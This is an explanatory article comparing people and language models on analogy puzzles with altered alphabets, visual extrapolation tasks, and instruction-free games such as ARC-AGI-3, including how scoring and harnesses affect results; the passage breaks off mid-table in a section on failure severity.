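GPT-3 had trained on a lot of text that uses the usual alphabetical order, and its success might have depended on that order. Hodel and West's *Response* (2023) argued that the original tests were not enough to show that GPT-3 could reason about new problems. GPT-3 did worse on their own puzzles, which used a reordered alphabet.

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) compared language models on usual and altered versions of tasks such as coding and spatial reasoning. Researchers call the altered versions counterfactual tasks, a term from that paper. The models did worse on them but still performed above chance on most, so they had learned some general skills along with habits that worked only under the usual conditions.

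Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 263 people, recruited online, and three GPT models on a large set of altered letter puzzles. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet to new places, or replaced the alphabet with a list of 10 or 15 symbols. The instructions that worked best for the models included the alphabet in use. These were the average accuracies over all alphabets, including the usual one:

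| Generalisations | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 48.8% | 35.0% | 45.2% |
| One | 35.8% | 33.3% | 17.5% | 27.1% |
| Two | 31.7% | 19.4% | 13.1% | 21.9% |
| Three | 26.0% | 16.0% | 7.8% | 19.5% |

On the simplest puzzles, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models' accuracy dropped with the altered ones, most of all with symbols. This difference shrank as the puzzles got harder. People's accuracy also fell substantially on symbol puzzles with one generalisation. With three generalisations, people and models did poorly even in the usual alphabet. GPT-3's figure for one generalisation is slightly inflated because it leaves out the symbol puzzles that people and the other models had to solve.

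Lewis and Mitchell also altered the digit matrices. When they moved the blank from the bottom right corner to a random cell, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 47.7%. People scored 71.5% on the original matrices and 77.1% on the altered ones. Replacing the digits with symbols made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy or people's. But the symbols had no order, so that version left out the puzzles in which numbers rise or fall, and neither GPT-4 nor people had to use an unfamiliar sequence.

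### The counting objection

The survey *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) interprets the results on altered alphabets as a weakness in retrieving relations, abstracting them and describing a problem in new terms. Webb, Holyoak and Lu propose a narrower explanation in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2025). To find the letter two places after v in a shuffled alphabet, a solver has to locate v and count along an unfamiliar list. Language models of the time were known to be poor at counting, so they might have found the right rule and still given the wrong letter.

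They tested this with the shuffled alphabet from the table above. One group of 99 people solved puzzles with steps of one place, and another group of 97 solved puzzles with steps of two. GPT-4 alone was right 21.7% of the time. When it could also write and run short programs, its accuracy did not differ significantly from the people's. The programs only converted letters into position numbers, and GPT-4 wrote them without being told to. In a control test, the same system scored 22.5% when told not to run code. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step improved its accuracy, but it remained well below the human average.

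In a 2024 preprint by Webb, Holyoak and Lu, GPT-4 attempted 120 puzzles with code and got 50 wrong, an accuracy of 58%. Nine of the errors were on ten puzzles that involved extending a sequence by a two-place step. In those nine, GPT-4 did not use code to measure the step and wrongly treated it as one place. The puzzles were public before this version of GPT-4 finished training, but it did almost as well with a second shuffled alphabet made for the experiment.

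In a separate test without code, GPT-4 correctly identified the distance between two letters of the shuffled alphabet only 10.8% of the time. The distances ranged from −2 to 2, so guessing among those five whole numbers would be right about 20% of the time if all five were equally common. This comparison is fair only if GPT-4 also knew the range, but the low score supports the view that it had trouble with positions.

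These experiments are good evidence that GPT-4 could find and apply the relation once a program had worked out the positions, but people did the whole task without code. Webb and colleagues answer that people also restate unfamiliar problems in familiar terms, and that GPT-4 converted the letters into numbers without being told to.

Counting explains errors with two-place steps better than errors with one-place steps, because Lewis and Mitchell had checked that the models could usually name the letter just before or after a given one in an altered alphabet. It also doesn't obviously explain why moving the blank in a matrix made such a difference. GPT-4 had correctly identified the position of the blank in all nine cells when asked.

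### Three alphabets at a Dutch school

*Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?* (Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues, *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics*, April 2026) added children to the comparison. It tested 42 children aged 7 to 9 from a Montessori school, 62 adults recruited online and four language models. Each model did the task 55 times with slightly different versions of the puzzles.

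Five puzzles used the Latin alphabet, and the same five rules appeared again in the same order with Greek letters and with a list of symbols. The rules involved moving one or two places forward, moving one place back and repeating characters. The researchers chose Greek to test near transfer, because its letters look somewhat like Latin ones, and the symbols to test far transfer. They told the children that the new characters were "secret code" letters.

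| Group | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |

The alphabet made no significant difference to how well adults or children did. All four models did significantly worse with the Greek alphabet than with the Latin one, and significantly worse still with symbols.

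The University of Amsterdam announced the result in a press release headed "Children score 67%, AI only 34%". Both figures cover only the symbol puzzles. The 67% is the children's average, and the 34% matches the average of the four models' scores (46%, 14%, 48% and 27%). Averaged the same way, the models scored 73% in the Latin alphabet, well above the children's 62%, and about 60% in Greek, somewhat below the children's 66%. The university added that the children did even better with the symbols than with the alphabets, but chance could easily produce a difference that small.

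The press release also calls the systems "four of today's leading AI models". All four date from 2024 and were already in the study's preprint, *Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (November 2024), so they were at least 17 months old when the journal published the study. They had to answer in at most ten tokens (words or pieces of words), which left no room to write out reasoning, and they could not run code.

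### Which rules failed to transfer

Stevenson and colleagues then ran simpler tests, one rule at a time, to find out what had gone wrong. The models applied the repetition rules without difficulty in all three alphabets, but with symbols they had trouble moving back one place or forward two. A solver can repeat a character without knowing the order of the list, but the other rules depend on it. The digit matrices fit this pattern, since replacing digits with symbols didn't hurt performance when the order didn't matter.

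Another test left out the analogy and asked which character came one or two places before or after a given one. Llama did well with Latin and Greek letters but poorly with symbols, much as it had on the analogies, so trouble with positions could explain most of its drop. Claude did about equally well on this test in all three alphabets, yet its accuracy on the analogies fell from 68% to 46%. It could find a neighbouring symbol when asked directly, but often failed when it also had to work out the rule. The ten-token limit may have contributed, because Claude had to do both without writing out any intermediate steps.

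Some of the models' errors were defensible literal answers, such as gc for gh. The models gave these between 5% and 21% of the time, while people almost never did. If literal answers counted as right, the four models would average 67% over all three alphabets, compared with 66% for the children. The overall comparison therefore depends heavily on treating the most common human answer as the right one. However, the models' average includes the Latin puzzles, where they did best, so it does not show that they would match children on symbols.

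The children's mistakes were usually further from the expected answer. In one puzzle, cd becomes bd and the new string is mmnn, so the expected answer is llnn. Three children answered mm. Six runs of GPT-4o gave lmmn, which has the right length and two of the right letters in place. On puzzles with this rule, children averaged 38%, compared with 81% for adults and 39% for GPT-4o.

### New to a model and new to a person

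The models could already list the Greek alphabet when asked, but the children did not know it. This violates an assumption of such a comparison, that the symbol list is about equally unfamiliar to everyone. The models listed the letters by name (alpha, beta), so Stevenson and colleagues gave the models those names instead of the letters themselves.

The symbols may have been unfamiliar to the models in a way that did not affect the children. Every character has a standard number, its Unicode value, and the symbols in the main experiment were not in that order. When Stevenson and colleagues sorted the symbols by Unicode value, Claude's accuracy rose from 40% to 72% and Gemma's from 4% to 36%. GPT-4o stayed at 60%, and Llama rose only from 20% to 28%. The samples were small, with standard errors of up to ten points, but the 32-point gains for Claude and Gemma are too large to ignore. The order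 of the symbols can evidently make the puzzles easier for a model, even when both orders seem equally arbitrary to a child.

Earlier puzzles may also have interfered. The models normally saw all their previous questions and answers, so that they could learn from them as people might. In a smaller test without this history, accuracy on symbols rose from 4% to 20% for Gemma and from 20% to 43% for Llama, but fell from 40% to 20% for Claude.

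People have some advantages in these puzzles. A child who has never seen the symbol list has spent years with other ordered things, such as numbers, queues and the days of the week. A sighted person can also find a symbol in a printed row and look at the one to its right, while a language model has to work out the same position from a sequence of tokens. These differences, rather than a weakness in analogy, may explain some of the drop in the models' accuracy.

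### Evidence from newer models

None of the language models discussed so far in this section is a reasoning model from 2025 or 2026. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (September 2026) tested two small open models on letter strings in the ordinary alphabet, with 500 prompts for each combination of rule and number of examples. Given two worked examples, both models solved most puzzles that replace the last letter with its successor. Replacing the first letter with its predecessor was harder. Gemma, one of the two models, got the changed letter right only 23.6% of the time, although it always copied the unchanged last letter correctly. Stevenson and colleagues found the same trouble with backward steps in the models they tested, and suggest that training to predict the next token makes forward steps easier.

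More capable models seem to have largely overcome the trouble with counting. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) tested six models on a letter-counting task. They were right in 80.3% of 3,000 trials without reasoning and in 99.3% with a high level of reasoning. Two Claude models made no mistakes in either condition. This evidence is indirect, because counting letters is a different task from finding positions in a shuffled alphabet. But GPT-4 had already matched people on shuffled alphabets once it could run code. A frontier model of late 2026 with time to reason would probably solve the simple puzzles in any of these alphabets, so the 2024 results are not a reliable description of current systems.

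### Visual analogies outside the training range

A multiple-choice test has a clear chance level, unlike a letter-string puzzle. *Learning Representations that Support Extrapolation* (Webb, Dulberg and colleagues, 2020) introduced one to measure how well networks extend an analogy beyond their training data. Each picture shows a green square on a grey background. The square's size, brightness, horizontal position and vertical position can each take 42 levels, but only one changes within a problem. If square B is two levels larger than square A, the network has to pick a square two levels larger than square C. There are seven options, so chance is about 14.3%.

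The networks trained only on levels 1 to 7 of each property. The researchers then tested them on five further ranges, the last covering levels 36 to 42. The table gives the average accuracy of eight networks per method.

| Method | Training range | Nearest new range | Farthest new range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context normalisation | 99.1% | 77.0% | 61.6% |
| Batch normalisation, averages from the test | 99.5% | 29.0% | 30.8% |
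| No normalisation | 94.8% | 23.9% | 16.7% |
| Batch normalisation, averages from training | 99.9% | 33.5% | 6.3% |

Context normalisation, the method that Webb, Dulberg and colleagues proposed, rescales each internal feature *z* of a picture as

CN(z) = γ·(z − μ)/σ + β

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that feature over the four pictures in a possible analogy, and the network learns γ and β. Suppose a feature simply measures size, and the four squares have sizes 1, 3, 2 and 4. The mean is 2.5 and the standard deviation about 1.12, so before γ and β the values become −1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and 1.34. Sizes of 36, 38, 37 and 39 give exactly the same four numbers. The later part of the network therefore receives familiar inputs, even though the squares are far outside the training range. Real features do not follow size so neatly, which may be why accuracy still fell to 61.6%.

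Batch normalisation, a standard technique, calculates the mean and standard deviation over many separate problems. After training, it keeps using the values calculated during training, so large, bright squares produce numbers outside the range the network was trained on. Networks using it averaged 6.3% in the farthest range, which may not be a true below-chance result, because the standard error over the eight networks was 4.3 points and a 95% confidence interval extends to about 16%.

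Like structure mapping, context normalisation drops absolute values and keeps relations. But the researchers helped the network by choosing what to drop and which pictures to group together. When they normalised over groups of five pictures, which mixed pictures from two problems, accuracy in the farthest range was only 31.6%. The network that continued a sine wave correctly had similar help, because its inputs already contained the repeating pattern.

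### When people miss the analogy

In a letter puzzle, the solver is told which example to use, but outside the laboratory people first have to notice that something they already know is relevant. Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak found in 1980 that people often don't, using a problem in which a doctor has to destroy a tumour with radiation. A ray strong enough to destroy it would also damage the healthy tissue it passes through. The solution, which few people think of unaided, is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions.

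Some participants first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress but cannot send his whole army down one road, because that would set off mines. He divides the army into small groups that approach from different directions. Webb and colleagues recount that people who had read this story were more likely to solve the tumour problem. Those who read it alongside two unrelated stories were much less likely to find the solution, but many succeeded once the experimenters suggested thinking about the stories. They could evidently use the analogy, but had not noticed it without help.

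In a 1983 follow-up, Gick and Holyoak found that transfer improved when people compared two stories with the same solution. Those who described the shared principle well were more likely to apply it to the tumour problem. People who see only one example often focus on its details, such as armies and roads, so they do not automatically extract the relation that structure-mapping theory describes.

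Webb and colleagues tried the same materials on GPT-3 and found a similar pattern. It missed the intended solution when it received the tumour problem alone, found it after reading about the general, and missed it again when two unrelated stories were added. It gave the right answer again when prompted to consider the earlier stories. This was an informal test of one model, and the well-known problem may have been in its training data. GPT-3 also had the stories in its prompt, whereas people can sometimes recall a useful case from years ago.

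People's steady scores on altered alphabets show that adults and children can apply a simple relation to unfamiliar symbols when someone shows them the example to follow. The scores don't establish that people are better than language models at analogy in general, because people's accuracy drops when the relation is more complicated, and they often overlook a useful example when nobody points it out.

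Using an analogy also takes knowledge of the new situation. In another experiment that Webb and colleagues borrowed, children had to move gumballs into a bowl beyond their reach, using real objects such as a walking cane and a cardboard tube. Children who had heard a story about a genie moving jewels between two bottles were more likely to find a solution like the genie's. GPT-3, which had only a description of the objects, could name the main correspondences between the story and the task, but most of its plans made no mechanical sense.

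## People and AI models in games without instructions

The letter puzzles come with an example of the rule and the list it applies to, but a player in an unfamiliar video game may have to find out by trial what the objects do and even what counts as winning. The best-known test of this kind in 2026 is ARC-AGI-3, where the top score among AI models rose from 0.50% in March to almost 100% in September. Part of that rise came from a change in the software that connects the models to the games.

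### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, described the test in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It has 135 turn-based games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo the last action or click on a cell. Nothing changes while the player is thinking, so quick reactions don't help. Players get no instructions. The models are told only, in their prompt, that they are playing a game, that their goal is to win and how to submit an action.

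Each game has several levels. The first is easy and introduces the controls, and later levels combine the rules the player has discovered so far. The designers wanted players to need only basic knowledge of objects, geometry, physics and agents that pursue goals. They therefore left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures such as keys or flowers, and conventions such as green for "go". They published 25 games as a demonstration. The official scores of commercial models come from 55 other games, which the foundation does not publish. These games are harder and have largely different rules.

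At a test centre in San Francisco, 486 paid members of the public made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. Ten people tried each game, and none of them had seen it before. The foundation considered a game for the test only if at least two of them completed every level. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people can solve each game, though a typical person may not be able to solve them all.

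### How the score penalises wasted actions

The foundation counts every action a model takes to complete a level, including those it spends on exploring. Reasoning between actions is free. The baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed the level. If the baseline is *h* actions and the model takes *a*, then

level score = min(1.15, h/a)²

If the human baseline for a level is 20 actions, a model that takes 20 scores 100%, one that takes 40 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 4%. The test stops a model once it has taken five times the human number of actions, so a model scores at least about 4% if it completes the level and zero if it doesn't. The limit of 1.15 prevents a lucky shortcut on one level from making up for failures on others.

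Later levels count more toward the score. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. A model that completes only the first three can score at most 6/15, or 40%, however efficiently it plays.

These rules can make limited progress look like none. A model that completed only the first level of every five-level game would score 6.7% if it was as efficient as the human baseline, but 0.27% if it took five times as many actions. The baseline is also fairly demanding because it excludes people who failed a level.

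### The rise in scores during 2026

When the foundation released the test in March, the four leading models it examined scored between 0.10% and 0.50%, according to the paper's April revision. Two slightly newer models were no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* lists them at 0.43% and 0.18%. The scores then rose quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
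| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Official set-up at release |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Standard |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |

The figure for Opus 5 comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), which also reports that the model completed five public games no earlier model had beaten. Both figures for Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and date from the same day.

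Several other companies' models have since reached or come close to a perfect score. ARC Prize's *Results*, with entries up to 20 November, lists Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and GPT-6.2 at 100%. The list does not give the harness for each score, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* says that results may come from either harness. Astra's listed score of 99.95% matches its score on the Provider Adapter, so the other near-perfect scores may come from that harness too.

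Many models still do very badly. Muse Spark Open scored 0.42% and Mercury 3 Preview 0.17% in October, and Inkling 2 Small scored 2.55% in November. A system's release date is therefore a poor predictor of how well it handles an unfamiliar game.

### One model, two harnesses

ARC Prize connects models to the games through two programs, called harnesses, which differ in what they keep from earlier turns. The Standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning, and it shortens long conversations so the model can keep using them, a step called compaction.

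Astra's two headline scores come from the same model playing the same games, so the difference between them is not a gain over time. The harness changed, and so did the setting for how much the model reasons. With reasoning at the maximum in both cases, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. At the lowest setting, it scored 35.2% with the Standard harness and 96.7% with the Provider Adapter.

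An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown a similar effect. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes tests of Sol with retained reasoning and compaction. With these settings, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first. According to The Decoder, Sol lost its reasoning after each action in the official harness.

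Measuring progress between models requires keeping the harness the same. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. With the same harness, the comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, still an eightfold increase in two months.

When a model loses its reasoning, it may forget what it had worked out about a game. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) examines recordings of Astra's play on the 25 public games. Astra completed 12 games and 137 of the 183 levels with the Standard harness, and all the games and levels with the Provider Adapter. The researchers found that it had correctly understood and later abandoned 55 of 221 rules with the Standard harness, and 4 of 132 with the Provider Adapter. This comparison is rough because the two sets of recordings reveal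 different amounts of Astra's reasoning, but it fits the explanation that the model forgot what it had worked out.

Astra's weights do not change during a game with either harness, but the record of earlier actions and conclusions does, and it influences the model's next choice. With a good record, a language model can detect that an action failed and try another, which the memoryless policies that Ghosh and colleagues studied could not do.

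ARC Prize has a good reason to prefer the Standard harness for comparing companies' models, because it gives them all the same conditions. For comparing models with people, the Provider Adapter seems at least as fair, since a human player also remembers earlier thoughts without writing them down. With the Provider Adapter at the maximum setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

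A harness can also contain help that works only for particular games. Researchers at Duke University built a harness while working on three public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0.0% to 97.1% on a version of a fourth game. This shows that the model could read the grid and control the game, so an inability to do either does not explain its very low scores in the official set-up. The help did not carry over to a fifth game, where the model's score stayed at 0.0%.

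### Whether any model fell below random play

ARC-AGI-3 is a poor test of whether models do worse than random, because random play scores almost nothing. The designers aimed for games in which a random player would complete a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts. They made exceptions for the easy opening levels, and in one public game a random player has a 1 in 355 chance of winning the first level. Even if a random player won every first level that often, and as efficiently as the human baseline, it would score only about 0.02% in games with five levels.

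The models scored 0.10% to 0.50% in March, above this estimate but too low to show much skill. The estimate is so close to zero that no model could score noticeably below it. In GameBench, random play earned about half the points, so models had room to do worse.

Random exploration did better in a small preview of ARC-AGI-3 in the summer of 2025. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition* lists the two best entries on three private games. The winner, StochasticGoose, scored 12.58% and completed 18 levels. It used a small network that learned during play which actions would change the screen, and it tried those more often. The runner-up, Blind Squirrel, scored 6.71% and completed 13 levels by building a map of the screens it had seen and the actions that led from one to another. Both explored as many possibilities as they could to find a winning combination by chance. In its review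 of the preview, ARC Prize concluded that some of the games were "too friendly to random search".

*Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) compares a random agent with the best entry that used a language model. That entry had to call the language model before each action, so it took only about 4,000 of the 96,000 actions allowed per game. A random agent can take all 96,000. If it completes more levels, that may be because it takes about 24 times as many actions, not because each action is better.

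The preview scores are also not comparable with those from 2026, because the preview had only three private games and the foundation later tightened its checks against random play. An entry that scored 12.58% in 2025 did not necessarily play better than a frontier model that scored 0.50% in March 2026.

### Whether the models had practised similar games

A high score on private games shows that a model can solve games it has not seen, but not how different those games are from its training data. The foundation warns in its paper that a laboratory could generate huge numbers of similar puzzles and train a model on the solutions. It suspects that this had already happened, deliberately or not, with the two earlier tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. In those puzzles, numbers stand for colours. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the right colour names in its reasoning, although the prompt had mentioned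 neither the test nor the colours.

Models are therefore probably familiar with the puzzle format, but this does not establish that they have learned the answers. There is less evidence about ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder reports results from Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games created by Guanghan Ning. Claude Opus 5's gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was far smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In one game built from common mechanics, Opus 5 wrote out the hidden rules before making a move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8.

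Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same type, but his test cannot show what data Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, replied that the results do not rule out a broader improvement in reasoning. Two games are too few to decide between these explanations. If Ning is right, the models improved partly because their training data came to include this kind of game, and ARC-AGI-3 is a weaker test of extrapolation than it seemed in March, when models scored low on it.

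NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game* summarises a more sceptical argument that Julian Togelius and colleagues made before the scores rose. They argued that language models play unfamiliar games surprisingly badly and depend on software tailored to each game. The later results contradict this for short turn-based games, since neither of ARC Prize's harnesses contains help with any particular game. But Togelius and colleagues consider a wider range of games and ask whether a system could learn any of them in about the time a skilled person needs, perhaps tens of hours. ARC-AGI-3 does not test this, because most of its games take minutes and the same action in the same situation always has the same result.

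### How people discover the rules

Liu and colleagues also recruited people online and recorded them as they played three of the public ARC-AGI-3 games, asking them to think aloud continuously. To take part, people first had to complete a practice game within ten minutes. The researchers kept only completed games, which left 144 recordings from 64 people, with almost 137,000 actions. For comparison, they collected 250 public recordings of language models playing the same games.

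They then listed 354 mechanisms in the games' code, such as "clicking a green support removes it". For each recording, they determined when each mechanism first took effect and when the player first showed a correct understanding of it. GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the labelling. The researchers checked 100 of the judgements about understanding and found 97 correct.

People understood 57 of 1,425 mechanisms (4.0%) before seeing them work. For example, one participant in a maze-like game guessed that a green spot was the goal and headed for it. The language models understood between 5.6% and 13.2% of mechanisms before seeing them work, depending on the model and the harness. The lowest of these figures is not clearly different from the human one, but most of the others are clearly higher.

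The models may have anticipated more because their training covered more games, or because the test games resembled their training data. The games in this study were public, so the training data could even have included descriptions of them. The models also stated more of their reasoning explicitly, which makes their guesses easier to detect.

In 37 of the 144 human games (26%), the player drew an analogy to something outside the game. One participant thought an object was a pipe that would transport the player, as in the *Super Mario* games, and dropped the idea when it did not work. Language models drew such analogies in 26 of 119 successful games (22%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. One model compared a game to peg solitaire, and another compared a different game to *Lights Out*, an electronic puzzle about switching off a grid of lights.

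The two groups differed more in how they explored and described the games. The models in the right-hand column all had harnesses with extra support for memory or planning.

| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Games with an analogy from outside | 26% | 22% |
| Games with a rough description of a mechanism | 50% | 14% |
| Information-seeking actions without a hypothesis | 41% | 11% |
| Information-seeking actions that test a hypothesis | 49% | 49% |
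| Wrong conclusions later corrected | 11 of 15 | 451 of 593 |

People often worked with a rough idea, for example that an enemy follows the player's path, without knowing exactly how far behind it stays. The models were more likely to write down exact positions and distances. One model recorded the five rows an enemy moved through and how many moves it took to return.

People also needed more actions to understand a mechanism correctly for the first time after its effect first appeared, about 91 on average compared with 24 for models with harnesses. Speaking aloud may have slowed people down, and the instructions asked for detailed comments rather than speed. Liu and colleagues also did not control for differences between the models, and they present all these comparisons as descriptive. Still, the data do not support the idea that people beat current models at these games because only people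 use analogies.

### Ten lives to learn a game

*Language and Experience* (Colas, Mills and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger human advantage over neural networks in ten games made of coloured squares, each with four levels. Players had to find out which squares were deadly, which they could push or collect, and how to win. Forty people each played five of the games without any advice, and the researchers compared the results over the first ten lives.

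The median human player solved nine of the ten games. A double DQN, a standard variant of the deep Q-learning described earlier, solved no levels. The language model Llama 3.1 70B, which was told to reason step by step and given a place to keep notes, solved at most one level in any game and none in seven of the ten.

The double DQN experiment compares how quickly people and the network learn. The network started with no knowledge of games, and ten lives are hardly enough for its training to begin, while people had years of experience with moving objects and games. The experiment does not show how a network would perform after training on many other games, and it does not compare the double DQN with random play.

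Colas and colleagues also built a learner that solved all ten games within ten lives. It starts with a set of concepts, such as objects that move, shoot, collide, destroy one another or count towards winning, and combines them into small programs that represent possible rules. There are far too many possible sets of rules to check them all, so the learner keeps 20 candidates at a time. As it gains experience *E*, it tries small changes to them and weighs each candidate *T* by Bayes' rule:

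P(T | E) ∝ P(E | T)·P(T)

P(T) is higher for sets with fewer rules. To estimate P(E | T), the learner replays its actions in a simulation that follows *T* and checks how often the same events occur. It plans with the most probable candidate and looks for collisions for which the candidates predict different outcomes. For example, if yellow squares kill the player under half of the candidates and are harmless under the others, touching one would be informative, though the learner also tries to avoid dying.

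This learner does not compare a new game with a particular familiar one, so such analogies are not necessary for learning these games quickly. But the researchers gave it exactly the kind of concepts the games were built from. A version given the true rules from the start solved most games in its first life, which suggests that discovering the rules was the main difficulty.

The learner differed from people in some games. In a game that requires quick planning to protect allies, it usually completed all four levels, while the median person completed none. In a game about combining objects, a quarter of people tried combinations as efficiently as the learner did, but 40% solved fewer than two levels.

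People can also learn from others. When participants read advice from an earlier player, the median number of attempts they needed fell from 4 to 2.25. But bad advice could limit exploration. In one game, a player who had read a false warning about green squares avoided them completely for the first three lives.

### Rules that contradict common sense

Prior knowledge can mislead players when a game departs from what they expect. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains 20 text-based games with unfamiliar or counterintuitive rules. In one game about office life, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted and hard work does not. Players choose from a list of valid actions, read what happens and receive a score at the end. They play most games five times and the hardest five games ten times. In half of the games, the characters, objects or layout change between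 attempts, but the rules stay the same.

The table shows the scores after the researchers put all the games on a common scale. The first column gives the player's score in the best round, and the second gives the average over all rounds.

| Player | Best round | Average round |
|---|---|---|
| Best person | 84.3 | 53.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 |
| Best five people | 75.1 | 47.1 |
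| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 |

The best person reached a higher peak score than any model, but Claude Opus 5.5 did better on average. Li and colleagues selected the best people by their peak scores, which favours players who had one lucky round. The figures therefore don't show how a typical person would do.

The top human players tried more varied strategies than the models and repeated actions less often. Some models stopped exploring once they had found a strategy that partly worked. In one run of a game about choosing dishes for a king with unknown tastes, GPT-5 Mini picked dishes by menu position, regardless of which ones he had rejected. Llama similarly tended to choose the first option in hexfolk. Stronger models changed their choices in response to the king's reactions.

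Li and colleagues also measured how much a record of earlier rounds improved the models' scores. Kimi K3 averaged 31.9 with no memory of earlier rounds and 48.0 with the full record in its prompt. Claude Opus 5's average rose from 36.6 to 48.2, although neither model's weights changed. Opus 5's scores rose by 11.4 points from the first rounds to the last when it had the record, but fell slightly when it didn't.

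Summaries of past rounds did not always help as much as the full record. In one run of a gem-making game, a method that rewrites the model's instructions after each round turned a single failure into a rule against many other combinations, one of which would have worked. With the full record, the model would still have had the evidence it needed to correct this rule later. A model can also remember a rule but use it badly. In a game about an inn, a model learned which rooms were safe for which guests, but did not plan ahead and left a later guest without a safe room.

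### Analogy, prior knowledge and learning during the game

The human advantage over a network trained from scratch depends heavily on prior knowledge. Dubey and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* by changing the pictures in a simple game without changing its rules. People did much worse when the objects no longer matched what they knew about things like ladders and keys. The time they needed rose from about two minutes in the original game to more than twenty in the hardest versions.

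The ARC-AGI-3 designers left out recognisable pictures of this kind, and people still solved the games, often within minutes. Knowing what a key is for can save a lot of time but is evidently not essential. More basic knowledge was still useful, such as the expectation that an object continues to exist, blocks other objects or moves as a whole. Without some assumptions like these, a player would have to consider far too many explanations for each change on the screen. Colas and colleagues' learner, unlike the double DQN, had similar concepts from the start.

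Prior knowledge usually did not reveal a game's specific rules in advance. In the recordings that Liu and colleagues studied, people understood 96% of the mechanisms only when these took effect or later, so they learned most of what was new in a game by playing it. The memory experiments in *Learn2Play Bench* show that current models also learn a good deal by playing, and Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that models play much worse when they lose track of what they have learned.

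Analogy is harder to measure. People mentioned something outside the game in only a quarter of the recordings, but they may have drawn other analogies without saying so. The count also leaves out comparisons between levels of the same game, where a player applies a rule from a familiar arrangement of objects to a new one. In structure-mapping theory, this transfer of relations can count as analogy too. Saying that something looks like a *Super Mario* pipe, however, may begin with a similarity in appearance rather than in relations. The participant who made that comparison had to test it to find out it was wrong.

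## How common and how severe these failures are

In 2026, a small language model lost 47 of 50 games of hexfolk to a random player, while a frontier model scored almost 100% on ARC-AGI-3. An average of results this far apart would mean little. Before asking how often neural networks fail badly in unfamiliar situations, we need to define "badly."

### Three measures of severity

Researchers most often report the drop, the difference between a system's average scores on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. They can also compare the system with the random baseline, or measure how severe its worst single error is. These measures can lead to different conclusions. Suppose random play in a game averages 20 points, and three agents each play 100 rounds on unfamiliar levels. Agent A scores 40 in every round, and agent B scores 15 in every round. Agent C scores 90 in 99 rounds and loses 910 points in the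 remaining one.

| Agent | Familiar average | Unfamiliar average | Drop | Compared with random play | Worst round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 40 | 60 | 20 above | 40 |
| B | 30 | 15 | 15 | 5 below | 15 |
| C | 90 | 80 | 10 | 60 above | −910 |

Agent A has by far the largest drop but still beats random play. Agent B was a poor player to begin with, so its score had little room to fall, yet it is the only one below random. Agent C looks best on both of these measures, but its worst mistake loses 910 points, the largest loss of the three. It is the best choice if a lost round only means lost points, but it may be the worst if losing 910 points represents a crashed car.

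### The seven cases compared

| Case | What was new | Result against chance | Likely cause | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a curve | Inputs outside the training interval | Worse than a constant for a sine, slightly better for x² | The prediction runs straight on or levels off | Inputs or earlier training that supply the right pattern |
| Classifying with a misleading cue | A familiar cue pointed to the wrong answer | Far below | Reliance on a shortcut | Removing the cue, or training examples that contradict it |
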